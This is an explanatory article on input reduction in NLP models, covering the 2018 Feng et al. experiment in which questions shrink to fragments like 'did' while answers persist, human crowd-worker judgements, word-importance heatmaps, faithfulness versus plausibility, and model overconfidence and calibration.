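# Human judgements of whether reduced inputs still support a model's predicted label

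## Highlighted words, model confidence and support for a label

Language models that answer questions or classify texts often give the same answer after most of the input's words are removed. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have shown people these shortened texts and asked whether they still support the answer. The results bear on the common practice of explaining a model's output by highlighting the words that influenced it most. Those words are sometimes not good reasons for the output, though readers can easily mistake them for good reasons.

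An early example comes from Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They gave a question-answering program a paragraph saying that in 1899 John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 for the inventor Tesla to develop a new lighting system, but Tesla spent the money on experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the program correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments". The researchers then left the paragraph unchanged and removed from the question the words that seemed least important to the program's answer, until only "did" remained. The program still gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. A person given the same paragraph and only the word "did" would not know what to look for, because the question might be about the year, the sum or the investor.

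### Labels, confidence and the tasks

A classifier is a program that takes an input and picks one label from a list. It computes a score for every label and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The label with the highest probability is the model's prediction, and that probability is its confidence (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018, *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*). If a film review gets 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative", the prediction is "positive" and the confidence is 0.9. The Tesla program can be described the same way, with every stretch of text in the paragraph as a possible label, and so can models that write text word by word. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, study two such models, Llama and Mistral, and treat the next word the model produces, for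 instance "Negative", as the output to explain.

A model's confidence in a label is that label's share of a total divided among all the possible labels, so it can rise just because the other labels' scores fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) makes this point about image classifiers. With two labels, one must get at least 0.5 even if the input is a single comma. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that the input contains much information to base a prediction on. The model also cannot abstain unless the labels include something like "not enough information".

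How much room there is for abstention depends on the task, and four tasks recur in this literature.

- In textual entailment the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair "entailment" (the hypothesis is definitely true), "contradiction" (definitely false) or "neutral" (possibly true). For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, give "There are animals outdoors", "The pets are sitting on a couch" and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as hypotheses for the respective labels.
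- In reading comprehension the model gets a passage and a question and, in the version that Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, introduced, selects a piece of the passage as the answer, such as "gravity" for "What causes precipitation to fall?"
- Sentiment classification asks whether a text, often a film review, is positive or negative.
- In fact checking the model compares a claim with evidence, and the labels that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, use are "Supported", "Refuted" and "NotEnoughInfo".

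The Tesla question comes from SQuAD, where in 2016 a system always had to choose some piece of the passage as its answer, so the program could not leave "did" unanswered. It could have spread its probability thinly over many candidate answers, but it concentrated it instead.

### Scoring words by removing them

The simplest way to find out whether a prediction depends on a word is to take the word out and run the model again. This is leave-one-out importance. Feng and colleagues define it as the fall in confidence:

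g(x_i | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without x_i)

Here x is the full input, x_i is its i-th word, y is the label the model predicted for x, and f(y | x) is the probability the model gave y. The label y stays the same even when the model would predict a different one for the shortened text.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels "a slow but wonderful film" positive with confidence 0.90.

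| Word left out | Remaining text | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | slow but wonderful film | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| slow | a but wonderful film | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| but | a slow wonderful film | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| wonderful | a slow but film | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| film | a slow but wonderful | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Without "wonderful" the classifier would switch to "negative", at 0.65, but the formula still uses the probability of "positive". Removing "slow" raises that probability, so "slow" has negative importance. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used negative scores to look for errors. They measured the effect on the log-probability of the correct label instead of the predicted one, so a negative score marks a word that makes the correct label less likely. One of their models gave "revelatory" a score of −0.90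 in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence whose correct label is negative. The predicted label is the better choice for explaining what a model did, because wrong predictions need explaining too.

Leave-one-out scores can understate the importance of words when a text repeats itself. In "a wonderful, moving film", labelled positive with confidence 0.97, either adjective is enough to support the label. Removing one might lower the confidence only to 0.95, giving each an importance of 0.02, while removing both might lower it to 0.55. Wallace and colleagues found the same problem with a variant of leave-one-out that replaces confidence with a measure of how well the training examples support the prediction. When several parts of a review conveyed the same opinion, sometimes no word got a significant score. A word with a low score may therefore still be informative,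 and the scores can change after every deletion. Input reduction, the procedure that reduced the Tesla question to "did", removes the least important word, rescores the rest, and repeats these steps as long as the prediction stays the same.

"Without x_i" can also mean different things. Deleting words produces strings like "a slow but film", which hardly any reviewer would write. Huang and Chan warn that such strings can be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model trained on. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, replace whatever they hide with an average value. They found that using zeros instead disturbed the predictions more, which suggests that the filler can itself act as information.

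Leave-one-out is slow because a sentence of n words takes n runs of the model on top of the original one. *AttriBoT* (2024), which applies the method to whole sources in a language model's context, counts one run per source plus one for the full text. When the context is long, this can take far more computation than producing the answer.

The gradient gives an estimate for every word in the sentence at once, using one forward and one backward pass through the network. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the model's confidence changes as each number changes slightly. Multiplying each number in a word's embedding by its gradient and adding the products gives roughly the confidence the model would lose if the whole embedding were set to zero. If "wonderful" had the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.2, −0.1),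 the sum would be 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, close to the 0.55 in the table. Real embeddings are much longer.

The gradient estimate treats the model's response as linear near the actual input, as Simonyan and colleagues did for pixels. But removing a word is a large change, and *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) proves that where the response is curved, the error grows with the square of the change's size. This error matters more in some cases than in others. Feng and colleagues used the gradient in all their experiments because it picked the same words for removal as an exhaustive search.

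A heatmap, or saliency map, colours each word by its score. Wallace and colleagues divide each score by the total for the sentence, then show positive values in blue and negative ones in red, with a light tint for a value of 0.05. The scores in the table add up to 0.56, so "wonderful" becomes 0.98 and is deep blue, "but" (0.11) is pale blue, "slow" (−0.11) is pale red, and "a" and "film" stay blank. Real heatmaps are usually less clear. On film-review sentences of about 20 words, leave-one-out highlighted 5.8 words on average and the gradient 5.3, many of which the researchers considered irrelevant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists both kinds of score among the standard techniques and notes recent adaptations to models that generate longer outputs.

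### Sufficient for the model, or support for a person

If a model run on a reduced input still makes the same prediction at about the same confidence, the remaining words are sufficient for the model. Carter and colleagues use this idea to look for a minimal set of words that keeps the model's score at or above a chosen threshold when a filler replaces all the others. They describe such a set as sufficient justification "from the model's perspective".

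Only people can answer the separate question of whether the remaining words support the label for a human reader. Researchers show people the reduced input alone and ask them either to choose a label or to say whether the text is enough to decide. The two methods can give different results because someone guessing between two labels will be right about half the time, even when the text supports neither.

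Human judgements of support also depend on how strict a standard the instructions set. Thorne and colleagues told the annotators of FEVER to imagine that they had "only the selected sentences" and to ask whether these gave strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. One test paired the claim "Shakira is Canadian" with a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer. Many people would count that as a refutation, but the researchers preferred "NotEnoughInfo" because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were not supposed to add their own knowledge of the world.

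Two invented reviews show how the model's verdict and a person's can part.

A classifier labels "We saw it on Friday and loved every minute" positive with 0.93 confidence. Given only "Friday", it still predicts "positive", with 0.91 confidence, because most of the training reviews that mention Fridays happened to be favourable. The word is sufficient for the model, but a person who sees only "Friday" cannot tell whether the review was good or bad.

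Another classifier labels the review "Lovely music, fine acting, and I would not change a thing" positive with 0.95 confidence. Almost anyone would still read the shortened version, "would not change a thing", as praise. But this classifier has learned to associate "not" with complaints, so without "lovely" and "fine" it switches to negative with 0.70 confidence. The shortened review still supports the positive label for a human reader, even though the model no longer predicts it.

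Both classifiers get the full review right, so their accuracy on ordinary reviews would reveal neither habit.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A rationale is the set of words or sentences that a person or model selects as the basis for a label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which collects several datasets with rationales marked by human annotators, describes rationales as "snippets that support outputs". This description covers both an annotator's rationale, which records why the text deserves the label, and a model's rationale, which is supposed to record what the model based its prediction on.

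There are therefore two standards for judging an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) calls "the information actually used" by the model. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. In the review about Friday, a heatmap with "Friday" in deep blue would be faithful but would strike most readers as absurd. A heatmap with "loved" in deep blue would look sensible but be unfaithful if the classifier had learned nothing about that word.

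Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two standards is dangerous. A judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending may mistake a convincing explanation for the real basis of the program's prediction. They also show that an explanation's usefulness doesn't make it faithful. In their example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

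Testing for faithfulness means intervening on the input and observing how the model responds. DeYoung and colleagues, for instance, remove a rationale or keep only the rationale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires, as part of its definition of faithfulness, that importance scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance. On that view, it makes little sense to call a heatmap faithful without specifying the interventions, because scores that correctly predict the effect of masking one word may be badly wrong about the effect of deleting ten.

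Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Participants in a study of reduced inputs can judge whether the text supports a label, but not whether the classifier relied on that text. If nearly all of them say that "Friday" gives no reason to call a review positive, then "Friday" is a poor reason, but finding out whether the classifier relied on the word takes experiments on the classifier.

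## The 2018 input reduction experiment

A heatmap highlights the words with high importance scores. Feng and colleagues instead deleted the words with low scores, expecting the important ones to remain. They were mostly left with fragments such as "did". They concluded that these reduced inputs "lack information to support the prediction of any label", and tested this conclusion with crowd workers. The workers did much worse on most of the reduced inputs than on the full ones, but their answers do not show that the reduced inputs supported no label at all.

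### The algorithm

In its simplest form, input reduction has four steps.

1. Run the model on the full input and record the label it predicts.
2. Score the importance of every remaining word to that label. Feng and colleagues used the gradient estimate.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score and run the model on the rest.
4. If the prediction is unchanged, return to step 2. Otherwise put the word back and stop.

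The procedure does not use the correct label or set a minimum confidence. In a task with three labels, the model can keep its prediction with a probability just above one third. A reduced input therefore keeps the model's prediction by design, but it is sufficient for the model only if the confidence also stays high.

Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can lead to a dead end. A question might get stuck at four words when a different order of deletions would have brought it down to one. The researchers therefore added beam search, which follows several orders of deletion at the same time. In each round the program may delete any of the few lowest-scoring words, provided that the prediction survives. How many it considers depends on L, the number of words still left:

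beam size = max(1, min(k, L − 3))

They set the maximum, k, to 5, because larger values gave comparable results. The program considers five deletions when eight or more words are left, four when seven are left, three when six are left, and two when five are left. When four or fewer are left, it considers only the lowest-scoring word. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) later used a maximum of 3 in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* and found that larger values rarely changed the outcome. The default is also 3 in the packaged version of input reduction in AllenNLP, a software toolkit for language research.

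The researchers used beam search to find the shortest possible inputs, which they thought would be the most meaningless. The crowd workers therefore saw extreme cases, and their answers are weak evidence of how people would judge texts that have lost only a third or half of their words.

### Tasks and models

The experiment used SQuAD, SNLI (Bowman and colleagues' textual entailment dataset) and the dataset from *VQA* (2015), which pairs each picture with a question about it, such as "What color is the flower?" Each input in these datasets has two parts, and the researchers shortened one and left the other unchanged.

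| Dataset | Left unchanged | Reduced | Model | Mean length before | Mean length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | paragraph | question | DrQA Document Reader | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| SNLI | premise | hypothesis | BiMPM (Bilateral Multi-Perspective Matching) | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| VQA | image | question | Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer | 6.2 | 2.3 |

For SQuAD, the prediction counted as unchanged only if the model selected exactly the same stretch of the paragraph. Longpre and colleagues explain that it makes sense to leave the paragraph intact because deleting words from it would also delete possible answers. If someone cut it down to only the predicted answer, the model would have to choose that answer whatever the question was.

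All three models used LSTMs, networks that process a text one word at a time, and were typical of the period. On ordinary validation examples they scored 77.4 (SQuAD), 85.7 (SNLI) and 61.6 (VQA). Current language models may not behave the same way when someone shortens their prompts, but the effect persisted in early models pretrained on large amounts of text. When Longpre and colleagues reduced SQuAD questions with two such models, BERT and XLNet, the questions still shrank to between two and three words on average. BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of cases.

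In the 2018 experiment, reducing the inputs slightly lowered model confidence on SQuAD and SNLI and raised it on VQA. Individual examples could differ considerably from this pattern. For the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street", BiMPM labelled the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction with 0.977 confidence. When the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", the label stayed the same but confidence fell to 0.706.

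### The Broncos question

One SQuAD paragraph describes where two American football teams stayed and trained before the Super Bowl. The Panthers practised at the San Jose State facility and the Broncos at Stanford University. Asked where the Broncos practised, DrQA correctly answered "Stanford University". DrQA predicts the first and last words of an answer separately, so each step has two confidence values.

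| Question at this step | Confidence in first word | Confidence in last word | Word deleted next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super ? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
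| Where did practice Super ? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super ? | 0.40 | 0.50 | (end) |

The first deletion, "Broncos", made the question unanswerable because it no longer indicated which team it was about, but DrQA's confidence hardly changed. A leave-one-out heatmap of the full question would therefore leave "Broncos" almost blank. Feng and colleagues blame the model for this, since the heatmap would correctly show how little the word affected the model's confidence. They argue that such models are overconfident on inputs that make no sense. When they trained the models to be less certain on reduced inputs, the fragments became longer and easier to read.

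They also describe the confidence as high throughout the reduction, but it stays high only for the first five deletions. DrQA multiplies the two confidences to choose an answer, and the product stays between 0.80 and 0.85 until "Where" is deleted, when it drops from 0.84 to 0.20. "Where" may have directed the model to a place name, though a single example can't establish that. Either way, the model was still sensitive to some of the question's words at the end of the reduction.

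"Unanswerable" is also a stricter standard than "without support for any answer". A person who reads "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" can tell that the answer is a training ground. The paragraph mentions two, so picking one at random would be right half the time.

### Two tests with crowd workers

For each task, the researchers reduced 200 examples that the model had classified correctly. In the accuracy test, one group of crowd workers did the ordinary task with the original inputs and a separate group did it with the reduced ones, so nobody could fill in a missing word by remembering the full version.

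The preference test compared each reduced input with a control of the same length, made by deleting words from the original at random. Workers saw the original with both shortened versions and chose which of the two they preferred. If input reduction kept nothing that people find meaningful, their choices should split evenly.

| Dataset and label | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reduced | Reduced input preferred to random control |
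|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

All the figures are percentages except the two SQuAD accuracies, which are F1 scores. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the right answer is "Colorado Springs experiments" and someone marks "Colorado Springs", precision is 1 because everything marked is right, recall is 2/3 because a third of the answer is missing, and F1 is 0.8. Rajpurkar and colleagues take the best match among several reference answers and average these scores over all questions, so an F1 of 31.72 does not mean that people got 32% of the answers right.

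The model's own accuracy is a poor comparison for these numbers. The researchers chose examples the model had got right and allowed only deletions that preserved its answer, so it scores 100% on the reduced inputs whatever they contain. A better comparison is with a model that was not used to choose the words. Feng and colleagues gave fifty reduced SNLI inputs from each class to another program, the Decomposable Attention Model, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. People averaged about 47% across the three classes.

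The workers' accuracy was also rather low on the original inputs. When Bowman and colleagues checked SNLI, individual annotators agreed with the consensus label 89% of the time. The workers in the 2018 study averaged 69%, on examples that a program had labelled correctly. On SQuAD their F1 was 80.58, compared with 90.5 in the dataset's own check, and on VQA they scored 76.11, compared with 83.30. Bowman and colleagues had deleted some random guessing from their data and then restricted the work to about 30 trusted people. Carelessness that would have occurred with any text probably explains some of the errors on reduced inputs.

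### Sampling error

If a share p of n independent judgements are correct, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 200, this is 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±7 points. The margin for the difference between two groups of 200 is at most 10 points.

By this measure, the falls on SQuAD (49 points), SNLI entailment (49), VQA (36) and SNLI contradiction (16) are too large to be chance, but the 2.7-point fall on neutral hypotheses could be. In the preference test, the results for SQuAD, neutral and contradiction are compatible with an even split. The VQA interval, about 55% to 68%, excludes an even split. The entailment interval is 35% to 49%, so workers may have preferred the random control there. But one result that far from 50% is not very surprising among five comparisons, so this is weak evidence of a preference.

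These margins assume that each figure is based on 200 judgements, but Feng and colleagues do not report how many people judged each item. The published percentages suggest that it was not always one person, because none of the preference figures is a multiple of 0.5%, as it would be with 200 single judgements. Several judgements per item would narrow the margins, but by less than the same number of judgements on separate items would, because people who see the same fragment tend to make the same mistakes.

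The SNLI figures for each class may also come from too few examples. The researchers sampled 200 examples "for each task", and SNLI is one task with three classes, so an even split would give each class about 67. With one judgement per example, the margin of error for the fall on contradictions would then be about 16 points, as large as the fall itself, and the preference for random controls on entailment could easily be due to chance.

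### Do the reduced inputs support no label?

On SNLI, workers did better than guessing, at least for the set as a whole. Their accuracy on reduced hypotheses averaged 47% across the three classes, against 33% for guessing. A habit such as favouring "neutral" cannot explain the difference. Workers who learned nothing from the fragments and chose "neutral" 50% of the time, "contradiction" 40% and "entailment" 10% would be right on those same percentages of the respective classes, which also averages 33%, as would any other fixed habit. The premises could hardly have helped either, because SNLI's writers supplied one hypothesis of each kind for every premise. The 14-point difference is about twice the margin of error even if there were only 67 judgements per class.

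Some of the reduced inputs in the paper's appendix still seem to support the predicted label. For the premise "a man in a black shirt is playing a guitar", the hypothesis "the man is wearing a blue shirt" was reduced to "blue", and the label was contradiction. Most people would probably choose the same label. "Sleeping" is similarly clear when the premise describes a man adjusting dials, as is "dog" when the premise describes a tan dog jumping over a toy. A single word isn't a very strange hypothesis in SNLI, because the dataset's writers could use noun phrases instead of full sentences. But "there are vehicles" was reduced to "are", which is too little to infer a label from.

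"Dancing" fails in a different way, because it supports a label other than the one the model predicted. The premise has a man and a woman dancing in the street, so a sensible reader would label the fragment "entailment". The model predicted "contradiction", which was correct for the full hypothesis about two men. The accuracy test counts the reader as wrong, just like someone who had no idea.

For VQA, the accuracy and the preference support different conclusions. The accuracy of 40.60% is probably little better than a person would get by always answering "yes". *VQA* reports a score of 29.66% for a program that does this, but the score would probably be higher on this sample, which was chosen from examples that a model got right. Models are better at yes/no questions than at others, so such a sample contains more of them. The best model in *VQA* scored 80.5% on yes/no questions and 43.1%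 on questions that called for neither yes/no nor a number. Yes/no questions made up 38% of the dataset but would make up about 55% of the questions that model answered correctly, and a person who always answered "yes" would score roughly 39% on those correctly answered questions. This estimate is rough and comes from a different model than the one Feng and colleagues used.

People preferred the reduced VQA questions to random controls 61.60% of the time, which is better evidence that the reduced questions kept some of their meaning. "What kind of pants is the girl wearing" became "kind of pants wearing", which is still easy to understand, and "what is the man riding" became "man riding". Other questions lost nearly everything, such as "what color is the skiers backpack", which became "color".

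The 40.60% score on reduced questions is close to the 40.81% that people scored in the original *VQA* study when they read the full question but did not see the picture. Removing most of the question seems to have lowered people's scores about as much as removing the picture, though the two studies used different workers and different samples.

How to interpret the SQuAD result depends on how well people would score with almost no question. Choosing a phrase from the paragraph at random gives an F1 of 4.1, but a person can do better by picking the kind of name or date that people tend to ask about. Feng and colleagues did not measure accuracy on their random controls, but Longpre and colleagues did in a similar test with 100 examples.

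| SQuAD question shown to people | F1 | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.2 | 82.3 |
| Reduced with BERT | 41.6 | 32.0 |
| Reduced with XLNet | 37.6 | 26.0 |
| Random control | 26.5 | 17.0 |

If 26.5 is also roughly the right baseline for the 2018 workers, their score of 31.72 is not far above it. (Longpre and colleagues list that score as exact match, but Feng and colleagues report it as F1.) In the 2020 test, people did better with reduced questions than with random ones. The 15-point gap in exact matches for BERT exceeds a margin of about 12 points, but the 9-point gap for XLNet could be due to chance. Reduced SQuAD questions may therefore help people a little, but most of their answers are still wrong.

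### What a forced choice hides

A worker who sees "are" and cannot tell what the hypothesis was must still choose one of SNLI's three labels, and some of these guesses will be right. An accuracy figure therefore counts both workers who saw support for the label and workers who guessed correctly. The proportions of the two can differ greatly between classes without changing the published numbers.

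Two hypothetical accounts of how workers labelled the SNLI fragments both reproduce the reported accuracies, apart from rounding, of 27.66% for entailment, 52.66% for neutral and 60.60% for contradiction. In the first, a fifth of the fragments in every class are enough to determine the label. Workers guess on the rest, choosing "contradiction" about 50% of the time, "neutral" 40% and "entailment" 9%. In the second, half of the contradiction fragments are enough, such as "blue" when the premise mentions a black shirt, but none of the entailment or neutral fragments are. Workers again guess on the rest, choosing "neutral" 53% of the time, "entailment" 28% and "contradiction" 20%. A table of the wrong labels workers chose would help distinguish the two accounts, but Feng and colleagues report only the share of correct labels.

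The guessing matters most for "neutral", because a neutral hypothesis only has to be possibly true, and a person who cannot make sense of a fragment may well think that it is. In *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023) describe the label as a catch-all that also covers pairs with too little information to judge. They distinguish annotators who find no strong reason for either of the other labels from those who find strong reasons for both, and argue that datasets should not lump the two together. A reduced hypothesis adds a third group, people who choose "neutral" because they have given up, and all three groups are marked correct when the correct label is "neutral".

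This is probably why accuracy on neutral hypotheses barely moved, from 55.40% to 52.66%. It is more likely that workers who could not understand the shortened hypotheses chose "neutral", which happened to be correct, than that the hypotheses kept almost all their meaning after losing most of their words. Accuracy was also low to begin with, so it had little room to fall. Even with full sentences, "neutral" is the label people agree on least. Bowman and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and found 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

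People can keep "neutral" and "cannot tell" apart if they have a label for each. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) adds a fourth label, "ambiguous", for pairs whose correct label depends on whether both sentences are about the same thing. "Neutral" is then reserved for pairs with enough information to show that the premise is irrelevant. Three researchers independently labelled 102 claims with the four labels and reached a kappa of 0.83. They belonged to the team that drew up the distinction, and they read complete sentences, so crowd workers reading one-word fragments would presumably agree less. Of the 1,143 pairs in the full collection, 135 were ambiguous, and many of those would have been labelled "neutral" under the usual three labels.

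The preference test also forced workers to choose between two short versions, so an even split is consistent with both being gibberish or with both being equally helpful. On SNLI, the two versions may sometimes have been identical. When a seven-word hypothesis is reduced to one word, a random control has a one-in-seven chance of picking the same word, and the researchers do not mention excluding such ties. Ties pull the result towards 50%, whatever workers think of the other pairs.

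Earlier work on the same datasets had let people signal that they were unsure. Workers who answered the questions in *VQA* also said whether they thought their answer was correct, choosing "no", "maybe" or "yes". Rajpurkar and colleagues let people submit a SQuAD question without marking an answer if the paragraph did not contain one. Feng and colleagues do not mention offering either option. With one of them, they could have counted how many workers thought a reduced input supported an answer at all.

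## Overconfidence, shifting heatmaps and a training fix

Crowd workers did badly with most of the reduced inputs, even though the models had kept their answers and most of their confidence. Feng and colleagues attribute this mismatch to two causes: neural networks stay confident on inputs unlike anything in their training data, and the importance of one word can change sharply when another is removed. They then retrained their models to be less certain on reduced inputs. After retraining, input reduction stopped earlier and left longer fragments, which people found easier to use on two of the three tasks.

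### Confidence far from the training data

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that many image and text classifiers are poorly calibrated, usually because they are too confident. They suggested that this results from how the classifiers are trained. Most learn by maximum likelihood, which means training adjusts the network to raise the log of the probability it gives to each training example's correct label. Once the network gets nearly all of those examples right, training can still improve this measure by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. Late in the training of one image classifier, its probabilities fitted the test data increasingly badly, even as its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

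If this kind of overfitting caused the input reduction results, a model from earlier in training should do better. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on DrQA after each pass through the training data, and the earlier versions gave similar results, so the effect doesn't require late overfitting, at least in DrQA. They conclude that models need a different training objective, but this test doesn't show that the objective is the cause, because every version also shared the same data and architecture.

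Their main argument is that maximum likelihood training doesn't reward a model for being unsure about a reduced question like "did". It adds up a score over the training examples, which in SQuAD are complete questions with answers.

Image researchers already called such inputs "rubbish class" examples, which a person would say belong to none of the categories. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed random noise to one image network. It made errors on 98.35% of the inputs, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. A much simpler classifier made errors on 59.8%, with an average confidence of 70.8%. They attribute these confident errors to the nearly linear behaviour of such models. If a score rises steadily in some direction, it keeps rising far beyond the training examples, and confidence rises with it.

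Feng and colleagues count reduced inputs as rubbish examples, though of an unusual kind. "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" is one word away from a real question, whereas a noise image is far from any real photograph. "Rubbish" is also too harsh a word for fragments like "blue", which still contradicts a premise about a black shirt.

Overconfidence explains how sure a model is of its answer, but not why it chooses one answer over another. The model that guides the reduction keeps its label because the procedure rejects any deletion that changes it. But the Decomposable Attention Model, which has a different architecture and played no part in choosing the fragments, agreed with BiMPM on 81.3% of them. With equal classes, a model that got no information from the fragments would agree on about a third.

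If the second model were merely overconfident, it would have been sure of the wrong label about as often as chance predicts. The high agreement suggests that the remaining words carried information that both models had learned to use, presumably from patterns in the dataset. Feng and colleagues know of such patterns but attribute their results mainly to poor uncertainty estimates. The two explanations are compatible, but the transfer result is hard to explain unless the patterns played some role.

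### Why one temperature for all inputs does not help

The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling. Before a classifier turns its scores into probabilities, the method divides all of them by a single number T, the temperature:

confidence = largest value of softmax(z / T)

Here z is the list of scores, one for each label, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Guo and colleagues choose T so that the probabilities fit held-out examples. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer to an even split, but the same label stays highest, so no prediction changes.

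On the Tesla question, DrQA's confidence was 0.78 for the full question and 0.91 for "did" alone. If we assume for simplicity that the paragraph offered only two possible answers, a temperature of 2 would lower these to 0.65 and 0.76, and the model would still be more confident about the fragment than about the full question. Feng and colleagues object more generally that temperature scaling fits the whole distribution of confidences and so cannot correct particular inputs. It also cannot stop input reduction, because that procedure checks only whether the predicted label has changed.

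Another problem is that Guo and colleagues assume the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the model's later inputs, but one-word questions come from a different one. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that image classifiers become less well calibrated as their inputs differ more from the training data, even after temperature scaling. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) proposes predicting a separate temperature for each input, since a single value can make correct predictions underconfident and still leave wrong ones overconfident.

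Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested several calibration methods on meaningless text. They damaged inputs in nine ways, such as sorting the words alphabetically or dropping the least important half, and counted how often the language model RoBERTa kept its original label. They report that temperature scaling made almost no difference, but it could not have made any, because it never changes the predicted label. They also retrained the model with label smoothing, which slightly softens the training labels, and with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already gets right. On an entailment dataset, these methods roughly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.11 to 0.06 and 0.05 respectively. But RoBERTa still kept its label on about 60% of the inputs damaged using the gradient, as it had before.

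They also tried rejecting inputs whose temperature-scaled confidence fell below a threshold, but this caught only 29% to 58% of the meaningless inputs, depending on the dataset. Confidence was somewhat lower on nonsense than on real text, but the two ranges overlapped too much for a threshold to separate them.

### How "advertisement" lost its importance

Overconfidence leaves a puzzle about heatmaps. Leave-one-out tends to highlight sensible words in a full sentence, so it is odd that a procedure which deletes only unimportant words ends with nonsense. Feng and colleagues explain this by what they call second-order sensitivity, and illustrate it with a SQuAD paragraph about a contest that QuickBooks sponsored. Death Wish Coffee beat nine other contenders and won a free commercial. The reduction begins like this:

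1. What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?
2. What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks?
3. What company won free advertisement due to?
4. What company won free due to?

In the second version, "advertisement" is the most important word and "QuickBooks" is the least important, so "QuickBooks" is removed. In the third version, "advertisement" has become the least important word, so it is removed next. The model's answer stays the same throughout.

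The four probabilities below illustrate how this can happen. They are invented, because Feng and colleagues show the coloured words but not the scores behind them.

| Version of the question | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| with both words | 0.90 |
| without "QuickBooks" | 0.89 |
| without "advertisement" | 0.60 |
| without either | 0.88 |

With "QuickBooks" in the question, leaving out "advertisement" lowers the model's confidence by 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Without "QuickBooks", the drop is 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01. Deleting "QuickBooks" therefore changed the confidence by only 0.01 (the first-order sensitivity) but changed the importance of "advertisement" by 0.29 (the second-order sensitivity). The model is also more confident without "advertisement" when "QuickBooks" is missing too, which is odd, but any such reversal implies it.

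Each heatmap correctly shows the effect of deleting a single word from one version of the question. Readers go wrong when they treat the colours as fixed contributions that the model adds up. Feng and colleagues point out that this reading is accurate only for models that take a weighted sum of their words. In other models, a word's importance can change as other words are deleted. Input reduction ranks the words again after each deletion, so it can remove a word that stood out in the full question.

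The colours may make the change look larger than it is. If a heatmap colours words relative to one another and all the scores are close to zero, a tiny change can turn the palest word into the darkest. The researchers don't report how often such reversals happen, so the QuickBooks question shows only that they are possible.

A heatmap can also shift while the reduced question still gives people enough to find the answer. The paragraph mentions only one winner, and most readers could probably still name it from "What company won free due to?" The reverse happened with the Broncos question, where the first deletion removed what a person needed but the model's confidence hardly changed.

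### Rewarding uncertainty on reduced inputs

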